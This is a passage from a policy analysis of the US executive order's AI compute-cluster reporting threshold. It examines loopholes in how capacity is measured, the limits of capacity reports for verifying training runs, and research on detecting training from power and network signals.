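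The ambiguity has its largest effect on Google's TPUs. Ironwood chips have a fast network that links the 9,216 chips in a pod at 9,600 Gbit/s per chip, and a slower one, which Google calls the data center network, that links pods to each other at 100 Gbit/s per chip. The order required *over* 100 Gbit/s, so if speed is measured per chip, the slower network doesn't qualify and each pod counts as a separate cluster. A pod's capacity is 2.1 × 10^19 OP/s at 16-bit precision and 4.3 × 10^19 at 8-bit, both below the threshold. An owner of 100 pods in one building would therefore have no cluster to report, despite having 21 times the threshold capacity at 16-bit. If speed is measured per machine, the slower network runs at 400 Gbit/s and the 100 pods form a single cluster.

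An owner could go further and argue that the fast network inside the pod is not "data center networking," since Google lists it separately from its data center network. BIS's introduction to the proposed rule uses only "networking," which would include the pod's network, but the regulatory text in the Federal Register uses "data center networking."

The wording favors a per-machine or per-link measure, because both texts refer to connected machines and neither mentions chips. That reading also fits the purpose better, since it would be odd to exempt an enormous training cluster because of how its maker divides up bandwidth. The choice of measure should matter less as networks get faster. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* lists the TPU 8t at 400 Gbit/s per chip on its slower network, which is enough to pass both tests.

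*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a university cluster with 880 GPUs on a 100 Gbit/s InfiniBand network, which is at the order's limit but not over it. That cluster had too few GPUs to reach 10^20 OP/s anyway, but an owner with 200,000 GPUs on the same kind of network could have avoided reporting by arguing that the network did not exceed the limit.

Using slower links between chips to avoid reporting a cluster may slow training only modestly. *MLSYSIM* models 512 H100s training a mid-sized language model and finds that the chips take 0.69 seconds to exchange their results for each 8.3-second step. Most of the exchange overlaps with calculation, so the delay is only about 0.1 seconds, or 1.2 percent. If links a quarter as fast made the exchange four times as long, and the same share of it overlapped with calculation, the delay would be about 5 percent. Larger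 clusters and larger models would probably slow down more. Still, a company that strongly wanted to keep a cluster off the government's list could have considered slower links.

### Five weeks to the model threshold

The cluster threshold is also related to the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues describe the order's cluster reporting as covering clusters that "could potentially be used in such training runs." Rearranging the formula for training compute shows how long a run of that size takes:

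time = 10^26 ÷ (peak capacity × utilization)

At the 34 percent utilization that Heim and colleagues assume, a cluster exactly at the threshold would take 34 days to perform 10^26 operations (10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.34) = 2.94 million seconds).

Utilization varies in practice and tends to fall as clusters grow. The experimental language model trained in December 2024 ran on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using AMD chips with a 16-bit rating of 192 trillion OP/s each. Its developers measured 125 trillion OP/s on a single matrix multiplication, the basic calculation in AI training, and about 109 trillion when training on one machine. With 4,096 GPUs working together, each delivered 52 to 64 trillion, or 27 to 33 percent of its rating. At that utilization, a cluster at the threshold would need 35 to 43 days to reach 10^26 operations.

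The order covered clusters that could complete a reportable training run in about five weeks. A developer willing to wait longer could do the same run on a smaller cluster. The table shows this for H100s at 34 percent utilization and 16-bit precision.

| H100s | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Capacity as share of threshold, 16-bit rating | Capacity as share of threshold, 8-bit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
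| 101,100 | 34 | 100% | 200% |
| 60,000 | 57 | 59% | 119% |
| 38,200 | 90 | 38% | 76% |
| 19,100 | 180 | 19% | 38% |

About 38,000 H100s can reach the model threshold in 90 days, and their combined capacity is well under half of the cluster threshold. The cluster stays below that threshold even if the owner has to use the 8-bit rating. Ninety days is not unusually long for a training run, as the runs planned in the study of Brazil and Mexico last 90 and 150 days.

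Faster chips don't remove the mismatch, because they reduce the number needed for the run and the number needed to cross the cluster threshold by the same proportion. Finishing the run in 90 days at 34 percent utilization takes a peak capacity of about 3.8 × 10^19 OP/s on any chip, provided the owner rates the cluster at the precision it trains in. The same is true of switching to 8-bit training. If utilization stayed at 34 percent, about 19,000 H100s could finish the run in 90 days, and their combined 8-bit rating would again be 38 percent of the threshold.

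### A discrepancy in the published estimate

Heim and colleagues give a higher number for what appears to be the same calculation. In a footnote, they estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. They don't show their working. With the standard rating, the calculation is:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7.78 million seconds) ≈ 38,200

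To get 60,000, each chip would need a rating of only about 630 trillion OP/s. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card, the H100 PCIe, with a dense 16-bit rating of about 756 trillion. Using that version gives about 50,000 chips, which accounts for roughly half the difference. Alternatively, the estimate may have originally been for a shorter run, since 60 days with the standard H100 would take about 57,000 chips. Or the footnote may include an unstated allowance for breakdowns and idle time. Using 60,000 standard H100s over 90 days would imply a utilization of about 22 percent.

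With the higher estimate of 60,000 H100s, whether the owner has to report depends on the unspecified precision. The chips have a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 OP/s at the 16-bit rating, well below the cluster threshold, and 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s at the 8-bit rating, which is above it. With the lower estimate, the owner does not have to report at either precision.

### The clusters in between

Heim and colleagues recognized that the high threshold would miss some clusters capable of training leading models. At 34 percent utilization, a developer willing to spend up to three months could train such a model on a cluster of between about 38,000 and 101,000 H100s, with performance measured at 16-bit precision, without crossing the threshold.

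A developer that owns 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations in about 69 days. It would have to report the model to the government, but not the cluster. If it didn't report the model, officials would have no cluster report to lead them to the data center. Renting a cluster of this size would at least produce a bill, so the missing cluster report matters most for developers that train on their own chips.

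The threshold is better for finding companies than for listing all their clusters. A company with several clusters of 50,000 H100s and one of 150,000 would have to report only the largest, but BIS could then ask about the others. Heim and colleagues valued the reporting duty mainly as a way to identify the companies that matter. The duty would miss a developer whose large clusters were all below the threshold, including one that kept them there on purpose.

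### Higher and lower lines

The main argument for a high threshold is that very few companies have to report. BIS expected to cover 15 or fewer, which it described as well-resourced technology companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the order's model thresholds were designed to capture future models, and that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. BIS also expected to keep revising the technical conditions, and said this might limit how many companies had to report as AI developed.

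A high threshold is also easier to defend politically, and it gives officials a small number of reports to read carefully. Better chips bring more owners over a fixed threshold every year, so starting high leaves room for that increase.

Some proposals set a far lower threshold. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a paper on finding hidden AI clusters from their electricity use, cites a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI. The treaty would require owners to register clusters with the equivalent of 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 OP/s. That is two ordinary servers, and about 1/6,300 of the order's threshold. The university cluster with 880 GPUs, which would have fallen below the order's threshold, includes 24 H100s that alone would exceed the treaty's.

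A threshold that low suits a treaty meant to stop secret training, because a cheater might combine many small clusters. In an industrial survey, it would have covered many universities, hospitals and small companies, few of which could train a leading model. BIS would have had to process thousands of reports to find the handful it wanted.

If the reporting duty was meant to find clusters capable of a training run at the model threshold, BIS could have chosen the longest run it cared about and calculated the cluster threshold from that. A 90-day run gives about 3.8 × 10^19 OP/s, and a 180-day run about 1.9 × 10^19. The argument that a lower threshold would burden owners is weak, because an owner of 38,000 H100s has spent a great deal on them and already employs people who know exactly how many it has. The stronger objection is that any threshold gives owners a reason to build just below it.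 A developer willing to wait nine months for its model could still have trained it on about 13,000 H100s without reporting the cluster.

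## What a capacity figure proves about training runs

A capacity report gives a cluster's speed, but the model threshold is a total amount of computation. To calculate that total from the speed, an official needs two more numbers, which neither the order nor the proposed rule required owners to supply.

Applied to a whole cluster over a given period, the formula for training compute gives a ceiling:

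training compute on the cluster ≤ peak capacity × time × utilization

Peak capacity is the one term that a capacity report contains. It is the "total computing power" that the order asked for.

Time means the seconds the cluster spent on training, which the owner did not have to report. The nearest substitute is the opening date that a company would have given in its quarterly notice under the proposed rule. That date sets an upper limit on training time, because a cluster that opened 60 days ago can't have trained anything for 90 days.

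The capacity report also omits utilization, so an official would have to borrow an estimate. Heim and colleagues use 34 percent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, the paper assumes 5 to 20 percent in its main text and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. The right value depends on the kind of training, which the capacity report also omits.

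An official who wants a ceiling that no developer could exceed has to assume 100 percent utilization. Assuming 35 percent is more realistic, but that figure is an estimate, and a developer with better engineers could exceed it.

### Two clusters over 90 days

Take a cluster with a peak capacity of 10^21 OP/s, ten times the cluster threshold. Ninety days contain 7.78 million seconds, so at 35 percent utilization:

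10^21 × 7.78 million × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^27 operations

That is enough for 27 training runs at the model threshold of 10^26 operations, or for one run 27 times as large. If the owner tells the government that it trained no reportable models, the capacity report doesn't contradict it, because the cluster may have spent the whole period answering users' questions. The report is also consistent with a claim to have trained twenty models at the threshold, which would take the cluster about 66 days.

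A cluster of 10^20 OP/s, exactly at the cluster threshold, could perform 2.7 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days, enough for two runs at the model threshold and most of a third. The official can now reject the claim of twenty models without knowing the utilization, because even at 100 percent the cluster could complete only seven. The official still can't use the capacity figure to disprove the claim of no reportable models.

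A capacity report gives a ceiling but no floor, so it can show that a developer claimed too much but not that it claimed too little. A ceiling below 10^26 can also clear a developer of suspicion, but this rarely helps, because the ceiling for any cluster large enough to report exceeds 10^26 within about five weeks. For the larger cluster here, it does so in little more than three days.

Whether the capacity figure rules out the twenty models also depends on arithmetic precision. A figure that doesn't state its precision does little to limit how much training could have taken place. Nvidia's Rubin chips are nearly nine times as fast at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit. An owner of such chips who reported 10^20 OP/s at the 16-bit rating and trained entirely at 4-bit could, in theory, fit about 24 threshold-sized runs into the 90 days at 35 percent utilization.

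These examples are close in size to developers' real computing supplies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's entire supply at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At the H100's 16-bit rating, the supply rose from about 10^20 OP/s to 1.7 × 10^21. OpenAI rents nearly all of this and spreads it over many sites, so neither figure describes one cluster. But the same calculation gives a ceiling of fewer than three threshold-sized runs per quarter for the 2023 supply and 47 for the 2025 supply. Since the model threshold is fixed, the ceiling becomes less informative about training each year that developers keep buying chips.

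*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Theoretical and empirical compute

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways of working out how much computation a customer has used. They call the first theoretical compute, which is the rated speed of the hardware assigned to the customer, multiplied by the time the customer had it and an assumed utilization. The second, empirical compute, relies on measurements from the machines, such as the built-in counters that record how many instructions an accelerator executes.

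Theoretical compute is easy to calculate from a bill, but Heim and colleagues consider it useful mainly as an upper limit. Empirical compute can be far more precise because it uses measured utilization instead of assumed utilization. If the counters on a cluster of 10^20 OP/s showed 5 percent average utilization over 90 days, the cluster would have performed 3.9 × 10^25 operations, and the official could rule out a run at the model threshold on that cluster.

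Even the measured total is an upper limit for any single run, because some of the operations the counters record belong to other jobs. To split the total among jobs, the provider needs to know which machines worked together and when.

A capacity report supports neither calculation, because it leaves the official to assume the hours as well as the utilization.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a good test of how much theoretical compute can show about a training run, because outsiders had a fair idea of where OpenAI trained it. Epoch AI worked from the cluster and the length of the run because it had better evidence about them than about the number of operations. It used satellite images and another analyst's estimate to put the cluster, a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and it estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days.

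At 35 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the high ends give 4.9 × 10^26. At 15 percent utilization, the low ends give only 4.6 × 10^25. So even outsiders who knew which model the developer trained, and roughly where and when, couldn't have been certain from these figures whether the run passed the model threshold. An accurate capacity report would have narrowed the capacity range, but outsiders would still have had to estimate the run's length and utilization.

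### What each kind of record reveals

A job-level record answers most of the questions that a capacity figure leaves open.

| Question | Job-level record | Capacity report |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the machines? | The customer or team | Not stated, only who holds the cluster |
| When did the work start and end? | Yes | No, at most a planned opening date |
| Which chips did it use? | Yes | No, only the cluster's total capacity |
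| Was it training or serving users? | Often, from a label or the pattern of use | No |
| How many training runs were there? | Roughly | No, only the most that would fit |
| Which named model did it produce? | Only if the developer labels its jobs | No |

The count of runs is rough because one training run can appear in the records as dozens of jobs. When chips fail, engineers stop the run, replace the chips and restart from the last saved copy of the model. An inspector has to piece these jobs together, and a developer that wanted to hide a large run could present its jobs as separate small runs.

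The developer's own records are the better source for the last row. A cloud company has no reason to know what a customer called the model it trained, but the developer's engineers know the name and need some way to find the right logs again. A developer that trains on its own chips therefore probably holds the most complete record of any party, but it is also the party with a reason to alter that record.

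A company's total computing capacity doesn't show how much its AI lab uses, which is a problem for analysts even when no one is trying to deceive them. Epoch AI estimates how much computing each of five leading labs used at the end of 2025. Its 90 percent range is 551,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents for SpaceX's AI business, 1.0 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind, and 606,000 to 1.6 million for Meta's lab. Epoch AI explains that the last two ranges are so wide because it doesn't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among their AI labs, cloud customers and other products. A list of the two companies' clusters would not have shown how they divide them.

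### How developers divide their computing

The available figures show that developers use only a small part of their computing to train the models they release, so capacity is a poor guide to that training.

The first division is between research and development (R&D) and serving users, which means running finished models to answer requests. Epoch AI based its 2024 figures for OpenAI on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. Its 2025 spending figures come from press reports for Anthropic and from share prospectuses for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

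| Developer and period | R&D computing | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The share of computing used to serve customers varies considerably. At OpenAI it was about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 explorer. Anthropic seems to have shifted toward R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Some of the apparent change may come from differences in accounting, because Anthropic's 2025 figure is based on second-hand reports and its 2026 figure on its prospectus.

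The second division is within R&D, between the final training runs that produce released models and other work. Developers also test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the final runs' share of R&D computing costs. They took the number of operations each model needed, converted it into chip-hours with an assumed utilization, and priced the hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure is about 12 percent.

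For OpenAI in 2024, the two divisions together leave about 7 percent of all computing costs for final runs. If a developer divided time on the 10^21 OP/s cluster the same way, its final runs over 90 days would use about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The ceiling for the same cluster and period was 2.7 × 10^27, so an official who expected final runs to come near it would overestimate them by a factor of about 14.

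Multiplying the ceiling by 7 percent would be the wrong correction. The averages cover a company's entire computing supply over a year, but a single cluster may spend months training only one model, as the Arizona site apparently did for GPT-4.5. The averages also measure spending, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

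A bigger problem for regulation is that Denain and Wu counted only released models as final runs and put everything else under experiments and other research. The order's model threshold applied whether or not a model was released. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then shelved it would have had to report the run, but Denain and Wu would have counted it as research.

Growth in a developer's capacity also does not show whether its training runs are growing. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D computing costs were on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

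All four companies in the table mainly rented their computing in the periods it covers, so their R&D and serving costs were billed and then recorded in accounts and prospectuses. A company that trains on its own chips pays for the hardware once, however it later uses the chips. Evidence on how computing is divided between R&D and serving is therefore scarcest for the developers that the cluster duty was best placed to reach.

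### Where a capacity report is strong

A capacity report identifies who could train a leading model. This is useful because few companies can, and many owners of AI chips don't try. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most computing together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A list of large clusters and their owners would give officials a manageable number of companies to ask about what the capacity figures don't show. The list works best for developers that own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so they would mostly be missing from it.

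The duty to report also creates an offense that is easier to prove than a hidden training run. A developer with something to conceal must either file a report and face questions or commit a violation that a utility company or a former employee could expose.

A capacity figure can show that a developer claims more training than its reported hardware could have done. A company worried about regulation would rather understate its training, but such a claim can reveal missing hardware. Suppose a developer announces that it trained a model with 10^27 operations in 60 days, and its only reported cluster has a capacity of 10^20 OP/s at the precision it used. That cluster could have done at most 5.2 × 10^26 operations in that time. The developer either exaggerated or used machines that it rented or didn't report, and an official can ask which.

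Capacity is also the right measure for catching a developer that evades reporting by splitting a run into stages and doing each on a different cluster, so that no single site performs 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies track the speed available to each customer as well as the total operations, because a company can then tell when a customer is working at the rate of a reportable run, even if no one provider sees a reportable total. A capacity report gives that speed for each cluster a developer owns.

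Finally, the quarterly notices would have given officials time to act, whereas a job-level record, though detailed, doesn't exist until the job has started. A 10^20 OP/s cluster listed on April 15 and opened on September 1 wouldn't complete a run at the model threshold before about October 4, assuming 35 percent utilization. Officials would have more than five months to ask what the company planned to train and how it would protect the result.

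### Whether that is enough

Someone who wants to enforce a training rule could fairly object that all this misses the main concern, which is a developer that trains a reportable model and doesn't report it. If that developer denies having trained the model, a capacity report is as consistent with its denial as with an honest developer's, so the report can't distinguish the two.

The report alone should not be expected to settle what training runs took place. The order paired it with a separate duty to report models, and the proposed rule followed each notice with a set of questions. Heim and colleagues similarly say that theoretical compute shows whether a cloud customer could have run a workload of a given size, which could be grounds for a closer look. Sastry and colleagues also list, as separate measures, using information about computing quantities to estimate what developers can do and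 requiring reports of the computing used in training.

This reply is right about the design, and knowing a cluster's capacity does make the follow-up questions better. A developer can answer "Have you trained any large models?" in one word, but if asked what the cluster was doing last quarter, when it could have completed 27 reportable runs, the developer has to account for the machines' time, and a false account has to be much more elaborate.

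But the reply assumes that somebody can check the answer. A cloud company can do this for the chips it rents out. Heim and colleagues describe a provider that checks recorded usage against a customer's claim to have trained several small models instead of one large one. When a developer uses its own chips, the developer itself has to answer the question. Heim and colleagues observed that the order specified no method for verifying what developers reported, and the proposed rule didn't add one. The government would have known whom to ask and what to ask, but it would have had to take the answer largely on trust.

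### Treating model teams as customers

Heim and colleagues propose treating a firm that supplies its own computing like any other provider, which would give the developer's logs a more definite form. The division that runs the company's data centers would keep records as if the teams that build models were its customers. For each job, it would record the team, the chips assigned, and when the team received and returned them. It could also ask the team to declare the purpose of any large job and compare the declaration with the measured usage.

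The cost should be modest, because companies of this size already have to ration their chips. Anthropic's software for assigning workloads to chips took "years of significant investment" to build, according to the company's prospectus, which Forlini quotes. Such software can presumably also record its assignments.

Developers can sort their computing by purpose as well. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they allocate computing, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Anthropic estimated that in a single week, July 13–20, safety work took about 6 percent of its R&D computing and research led by AI systems took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A company that can say how much of its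 research computing went to safety could probably also say how much went to its largest training run.

These records are not independent, because a data center division and a model team have the same shareholders and chief executive. Heim and colleagues warn that when the provider and the developer are one firm, or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting," since both profit from fast progress. Heim and colleagues call for more outside scrutiny in such cases, including a whistleblower scheme, and possibly licenses for providers and rules that keep providers and developers separate.

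The records would still be worth having, because a capacity report gives an inspector a total to check them against. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the developer must log every one of them as part of a job, idle time or repairs. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 80 million chip-hours at 35 percent utilization. If the developer deleted the run from the log, more than a third of the cluster's time would be missing. To hide the run, it would have to log those hours as something else and keep the false entries consistent with its electricity use, its staff's recollections and the amount of work it claims to have done for users.

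That requires an inspector who can see the log, and preferably one who arrives unannounced or works on site. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks to test whether providers report their clusters honestly, and inspectors could check the job records on the same visits. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor measures such as how Anthropic allocates its computing. With that access, they could choose a week themselves and trace the jobs back to the machines. However, the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic would decide whom to admit.

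A hidden run is also harder to detect on a larger cluster. On a cluster of a million H100s, the same run would take under 4 percent of the chip-hours available in 90 days. A developer could lose that much to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments without raising suspicion, so an inspector who only checked that the log added up would probably miss the run.

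## Experiments on identifying workloads and on training across several sites

An inspector who doubts a developer's log needs other evidence of what the chips were doing. Researchers have tested whether power use and network traffic can provide it without anyone reading the developer's code. Their results affect how much an official could learn at a reported site. The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, on the assumption that a large training run has to take place at one site. Engineers have separately tested that assumption, and their results affect whether a site is the right thing to report.

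### What training looks like from outside

When a model answers a user, data moves through it in one direction, called a forward pass, to produce the next piece of text. Training adds two phases. The chip works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter (internal number) should change to reduce the error, and then an optimizer update makes the changes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update is the most recognizable phase. It appears as a brief, deep dip in the chip's power draw. They expect memory speed to limit the update more than arithmetic does.

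When a large cluster trains a model, the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. Serving a model doesn't produce a regular cycle like this, because requests start and finish at different times and the software keeps regrouping them.

The cycle also appears in network traffic, as a burst between the same chips at the end of each step, and in the chips' built-in performance counters. Computing centers have collected counter data for years. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes a set of 3,430 labeled jobs from one university system, with records of processor use, memory use and temperature.

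To identify a workload from signals such as power draw, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples. They record many known workloads and reduce each recording to a few dozen numbers, such as how strongly the power draw varies at different frequencies. The classifier learns which combinations of these numbers distinguish one kind of work from another, and the researchers then test it on recordings it hasn't seen. The most realistic tests use AI models that were left out of the training examples entirely, because inspectors won't have recorded a developer's newest model before.

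### Power measured at one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each recorded while serving and during three types of training, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. Their classifier first labels the work as AI or not, then labels AI work as training or serving. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that weren't in its training data. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so a slower and cheaper probe would probably be enough.

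The study used only one chip, so it is less clear how well the method works on other hardware. Rahman and Tajdari tested performance counters more broadly and reached about 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU, according to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). In both studies, the classifier missed more training in some of the tests where the researchers disguised it.

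Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The inspector first records the chip doing the work its operator has declared, such as serving users and sitting idle, and then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor sounded an alarm only when three out of five successive readings looked wrong, to avoid reacting to a single odd reading. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

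At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would give about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but an inspector couldn't investigate chips one by one. It would be more practical to monitor a sample of chips and look for many alarms at once, which a large training run should produce.

The monitor worked poorly when the declared work changed. When Kimpson left idle time out of the initial recordings, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle. It also flagged every reading taken while the chip was processing users' prompts, which the recordings had also left out. A developer that introduces new products and models every few months would need new recordings each time, and an inspector would have to be there to make them.

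A different mistake made the monitor flag only 0.17 percent of readings from ordinary training. Kimpson had used recordings of the idle chip to set the alarm threshold but had left them out of the data that the monitor learned from. The monitor's behavior during declared work would not have revealed the fault. Kimpson's remedy is to run some known training on the chip and check that the alarm goes off.

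### Power measured at the building

A probe on every chip is unrealistic for a large cluster. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether one meter on the building's power supply could be enough to identify the workload. They simulated a data center in which one main job uses 90 percent of the AI power and eight small training jobs share the rest. They then tried to tell from the total power use whether the main job was training a model or serving users.

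Their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, using five minutes of data from a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Utilities' billing meters typically record a total at intervals of 15 minutes or longer, so someone would have to install a faster meter.

Training runs are hard to detect mainly because their rhythm drifts. Each step waits for the slowest chip, so a run slows down when one chip overheats or a network link gets congested. A simple test for a rhythm at one fixed frequency caught 98 percent of perfectly steady runs, but only 59 percent when the pace varied slightly and 23 percent when it varied more. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that tracks a tone as its frequency changes.

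A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute reading comes to about three false alarms a day at each site. That is manageable for the few sites over the cluster threshold, especially if officials look at a whole day of readings before acting.

This evidence is weaker than the 96 percent figure makes it seem, because all of it comes from a simulation. Other equipment with a steady cycle can also set off the detector. Data center operators also have their own reasons to smooth swings in power use, because the swings can destabilize the grid. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a description of its newest AI data centers, lists three ways the company does this: running extra work when activity is low, limiting the power that GPUs can draw, and storing energy on site. These measures would probably weaken the signal at the meter. Kimpson and colleagues tested partial smoothing but not storage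 large enough to flatten the load completely.

### Network traffic

The most convincing result from a real cluster comes from network records. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a production training platform with hundreds of users, where the operator couldn't see its tenants' code or settings. They used the platform's network switches' records of which machine sent data to which, when, and how much, but not the content of the data. GPUs working on the same training job exchange data only with one another, so they could find the jobs by grouping the GPUs that communicated.

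They identified 19 training jobs from one minute of these records on 2,880 GPUs and checked the results with the teams running the jobs. On a separate job with 1,024 GPUs, they reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3 percent of the timing in the training software's logs.

If an operator repeated this every minute for three months, it would have something close to a record of each job. An official could then calculate a ceiling on training compute for each job instead of for the whole cluster. But the researchers ran their test on a cluster used for training, so the test doesn't show whether network traffic can be used to tell training from serving. Like training, serving a large model takes several machines that exchange data.

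None of these methods shows what a model was trained to do. Heim and colleagues concluded that a compute provider can't verify details such as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may also become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Reinforcement learning is an obvious case, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, as it does when serving users. Gargiulo and Kulp did not include reinforcement learning in their recordings, and neither did Kimpson.

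### Who would take the measurements

The cloud company can take the measurements on a rented cluster, as the operator of the training platform did, but a developer owns the switches and counters in its own cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that reads the counters, so an outsider can't be sure the figures are genuine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that measurements backed by security features in the hardware would give more confidence that a report came from the chips it describes. Chip makers would have to support this, and the developer would still be the one passing on the reports.

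An outside party could use its own probe on individual chips, but Gargiulo and Kulp say this requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. The meter at the building is the least intrusive option. Kimpson and colleagues envisage clamping it to a power cable at an existing data center and securing it against tampering.

Section 705 might have allowed officials to visit and inspect, but installing a permanent meter in a private building goes much further. If the government had that authority, a capacity report listing clusters by site would give officials the address where the meter should go and the size of the cluster, from which they could estimate how much power a full-scale run should draw.

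### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A single site may not contain the whole training run. Ordinary training is synchronous. The developer puts a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and gives each group different data. Each group calculates its own corrections to the model, and all the groups average their corrections before the next step begins. This keeps the copies identical, but every group has to wait for the slowest.

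Each parameter has one correction, so a full set for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. A single 100 Gbit/s connection takes 16 seconds to carry this, and a 1 Gbit/s connection takes almost 27 minutes. If the calculations for each step take ten seconds, the slower connection would leave the chips idle more than 99 percent of the time. Developers avoid this by using many fast connections in parallel.

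Distance between sites limits training less than bandwidth does. A signal travels 700 miles through optical fiber in about six milliseconds, which is negligible for groups of chips that average their corrections once every few seconds. The delay is more serious for chips that share a single copy of the model, because they exchange partial results many times within each step. A developer with fast enough connections can therefore train across several buildings by keeping each copy of the model within one building.

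### Production training across data centers

Google was already training across several sites when the Biden administration wrote its definition of a cluster. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, appeared weeks after President Biden signed the order. It says that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model, on TPUs in multiple data centers. Training was synchronous, and Google's own network between the sites was fast enough to support it.

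Google also trained a later model across multiple data centers, using several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the machines spent 93 percent of that run making useful progress, a measure called "goodput." Goodput was 97 percent for the first Gemini generation, which trained at a smaller scale.

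The figures show that a developer can train a leading model across data centers and lose very little time. The four-point difference doesn't measure the effect of distance, because Gemini Ultra's training was also spread over several sites and larger runs have more breakdowns. Better handling of failures is a large part of the reason so little time was lost. When some chips broke down during the Gemini 2.5 run, the system continued with the rest after tens of seconds, where it would previously have waited ten minutes or more for replacements.

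In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta over a dedicated fiber network, so that a single training job can run across both. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*), and each is designed for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at a single facility. Alistair Speirs, a manager at the company, described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job" (Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*).

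Google Cloud made a larger claim in April 2026, when it said it could connect 134,000 of its TPU 8t chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into one training cluster. At the chip's 4-bit rating, the single data center would reach about 1.7 × 10^21 OP/s, or 17 times the cluster threshold, and the combined sites would reach at least 1.26 × 10^22 OP/s, or 126 times the threshold. Like Microsoft's claim, this one describes what the network can do. The Gemini reports are stronger evidence because they describe models that Google had finished training.

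### Training that synchronizes less often

Google and Microsoft could afford private networks between their sites. A second line of research reduces how much data the sites have to exchange. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google developed.

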